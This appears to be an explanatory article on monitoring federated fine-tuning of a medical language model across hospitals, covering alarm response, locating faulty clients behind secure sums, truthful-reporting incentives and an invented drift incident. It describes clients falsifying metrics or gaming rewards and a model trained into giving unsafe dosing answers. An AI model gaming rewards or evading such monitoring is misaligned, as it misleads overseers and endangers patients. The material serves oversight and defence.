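The table assumes that software checks find every fault and that dishonest clinics repeat their false reports. Even then, almost half the remaining suspects have done nothing wrong. A better detector would help less than the two follow-up steps, because even if it caught all 30 clinics with false reports or gamed rewards, their share of the first alarms would rise only to 27%.

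### The order of response

Cheap steps that explain many alarms should come before steps that disrupt training.

1. Rule out software and unit faults by comparing program versions, model hashes and settings. Phones may run software many months older than the engineers expect, as Google's engineers reported in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019). Their phones logged every stage of a round, so the engineers could tell a failed upload from a crash during training.
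2. Repeat the measurement on the same model with fresh prompts. Meta's analysts can go from a new query to results within a day, according to Srinivas and colleagues, though each repeat uses some of the privacy budget.
3. Compare cohorts, such as phones with old and new software. Daly and colleagues warn that such groups stop being independent when they have to wait for each other in the same round.
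4. Run probe prompts on the shared model and, where possible, on each client's update.
5. Hold back or down-weight the updates of suspected clients.
6. Return to an earlier model. The last round in which the CUSUM was zero gives a rough date for the start of the problem. In the slow fall above that is round 5, so returning there from round 17 would discard 12 rounds of training.

If patients could be harmed, the coordinator should withdraw the model before investigating. Some alarms also require an immediate stop. Under GovTech Singapore's *operations monitoring* guidance, operators should pause training when the privacy budget runs out and block a run when a client's data fail validation. Its companion page, *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations*, requires someone to be assigned responsibility for incident response and rollback before the system goes into production.

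### Finding one client behind a sum

A coordinator that sees only sums can't repeat one hospital's measurement, probe its update or reduce its weight. It can still measure the total again, probe the combined model, pause the whole round, restore an earlier model and ask every hospital to check its software. It can compare cohorts only if each cohort has its own secure sum.

Overlapping groups can narrow the search for a faulty client. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which five clients form two groups. Here, the groups would be hospitals A, B and D and hospitals B, C and E. If exactly one hospital is faulty and both groups' sums look wrong, it must be B. If only the first group's sum looks wrong, it could be A or D. When every group contains a faulty client, the method flags every client. Xhemrishi and colleagues tested it on image classifiers with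 poisoned training data, not on reported metrics.

They also prove how much the search reduces privacy. Clients keep only the protection of a secure sum over r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients whose values the coordinator can isolate by combining the group sums. For these two groups, r is 3. But a coordinator that raised the alarm from the total over all five hospitals already has a third sum, so r falls to 1. If the hospitals counted 20, 35, 12, 16 and 12 refusals, the total is 95 and the group sums are 71 and 59. The coordinator can calculate hospital B's exact count as 71 + 59 − 95 = 35. Noise that protects individual patients at ε = 1 per sum would change this result by only about 2 refusals.

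### Rewarding clients with a metric that also monitors them

Wang and colleagues treat a low training weight on correctness as a sign of progress, so they give clients that report a low weight more influence over the shared model. Under their formula, two clients that both report 0.5 have equal influence. If one falsely reports 0.25, its share of the influence rises to 88%.

The false value would also look like progress on a monitoring chart, so the client would gain influence and hide its lack of progress at once. This is the main argument against using one metric for both purposes.

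The coordinator can reward careful reporting without rewarding high values. It could pay a fixed fee for each complete report and withhold the fee if a random recheck finds missing work. This would address the objection that clients have no reason to measure carefully if nothing depends on the result. Hospital D, for example, tested too few messages to save computing time, and removing bonuses wouldn't change that.

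If a bonus has to depend on the value, the penalty for failing a recheck must be large. Hospital B earned an extra €30,000 by lying. With a 10% chance of detection, it would still profit on average unless the fine exceeded €270,000. Fixing the weights by contract avoids this problem and leaves the reward statistics available for monitoring.

### Paying for truthful reports

Clients may exaggerate their updates even when they only want a model that works well on their own data. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four clients in which one triples its gradient, the change it requests to the model. That client's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while another client's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. The paper proposes payments between clients that make honest updates nearly the best choice for each client,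 provided that the others are honest.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that submit reward models to a fine-tuning service. Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating how much it values its least favourite answers. The paper extends a standard auction rule that charges each participant for the loss its report causes the others. Reporting honestly is then each group's best choice whatever the others do, but the provider has to see every reward model.

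*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment method that doesn't require known correct answers. It pays two clients one unit when their answers to the same task agree and subtracts one unit when their answers to two different tasks agree. If both clients are right 90% of the time on balanced yes-or-no questions, they agree on 82% of shared tasks and 50% of unrelated ones, so the average payment is 0.32 units. Clients that always answer "yes" agree every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

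Other schemes compare a report with a benchmark. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) proposes a penalty based on the squared distance between a client's message and the server's estimate. *Truthful Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning with Crowdsourced Data Labeling* (2023) lets the server test the model on cases whose true labels become available later.

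| Scheme | Main assumption | Use for the hospitals' private metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Chakarov and colleagues | Other clients are honest, and their data differ by a limited amount | Covers weight updates, not metrics |
| Sun and colleagues | The provider sees all reward models, and clients value the result in money | Conflicts with private reward functions |
| Witt and colleagues | Most clients are honest and answer shared questions in fixed categories | Could work for labelling shared probes, but not for private averages |
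| *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* | The server's estimate is a fair benchmark for everyone | Charges honest hospitals with unusual patients |
| *Truthful Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning with Crowdsourced Data Labeling* | True labels appear later, and other clients are honest | Suits next-word prediction better than patient replies |

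None of these schemes directly rewards clients for honestly reporting an average over private messages, because the coordinator has no second observation of the same quantity. For hospitals, a fixed fee with random rechecks is simpler and requires fewer assumptions about how clients behave.

### An incident from first reading to decision

In this invented case, five hospitals report refusals only through secure sums. Each round, they test the shared model on 2,000 messages about high doses of medicine. The model refused 40% of them in rounds 1 to 8, and each reading has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points.

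The next four readings are 38.2%, 37.6%, 37.5% and 37.3%. All are above the fixed limit of 36.7%, but the CUSUM rises to 1.1, 2.8, 4.6 and then 6.5, which sets off the alarm in round 12.

The coordinator asks all five hospitals to check their software. Hospital C finds that it installed a new refusal classifier in round 9, which gives a refusal rate 3 points lower than the old one on the same drafts. This lowered the combined rate by 0.6 points. Corrected for this change, the CUSUM is 4.4, which is below the threshold, so the coordinator could reasonably close the case.

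It repeats the measurement instead, with the old classifier and fresh messages, and gets 37.4%. Counting this as another reading brings the CUSUM to 6.2. The hospitals then run the round 12 model on messages saved from round 8. It refuses 37.6% of them, whereas the round 8 model refused 40.2%, so a change in patients' messages can't explain the fall.

Next, the coordinator gives both models 1,000 probes about exceeding a maximum dose. The older model refuses 620 and the newer one refuses 578. The newer model answers 50 probes that the older one refused and refuses 8 that the older one answered, an imbalance of 5.5 standard errors. Clinicians read the 50 new answers and judge 31 of them unsafe.

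The coordinator withdraws the round 12 model that day and restores the version from round 8, when the CUSUM was last at zero. It can't hold back one hospital's updates, so it pauses training for everyone. It decides against overlapping sums, which would expose one hospital's count, and asks each hospital to list its changes since round 8. Hospital D had updated its scoring program during round 8 to give full marks for direct answers. The hospital's reports were all accurate, but its training had taught the model to refuse less.

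Hospital D restores the old program, and training resumes from the round 8 model. The next three readings are 40.3%, 39.6% and 40.2%, which fit the explanation but don't prove that hospital D caused the whole fall. The coordinator imposes no penalty but requires every later report to include a hash of the hospital's scoring program.
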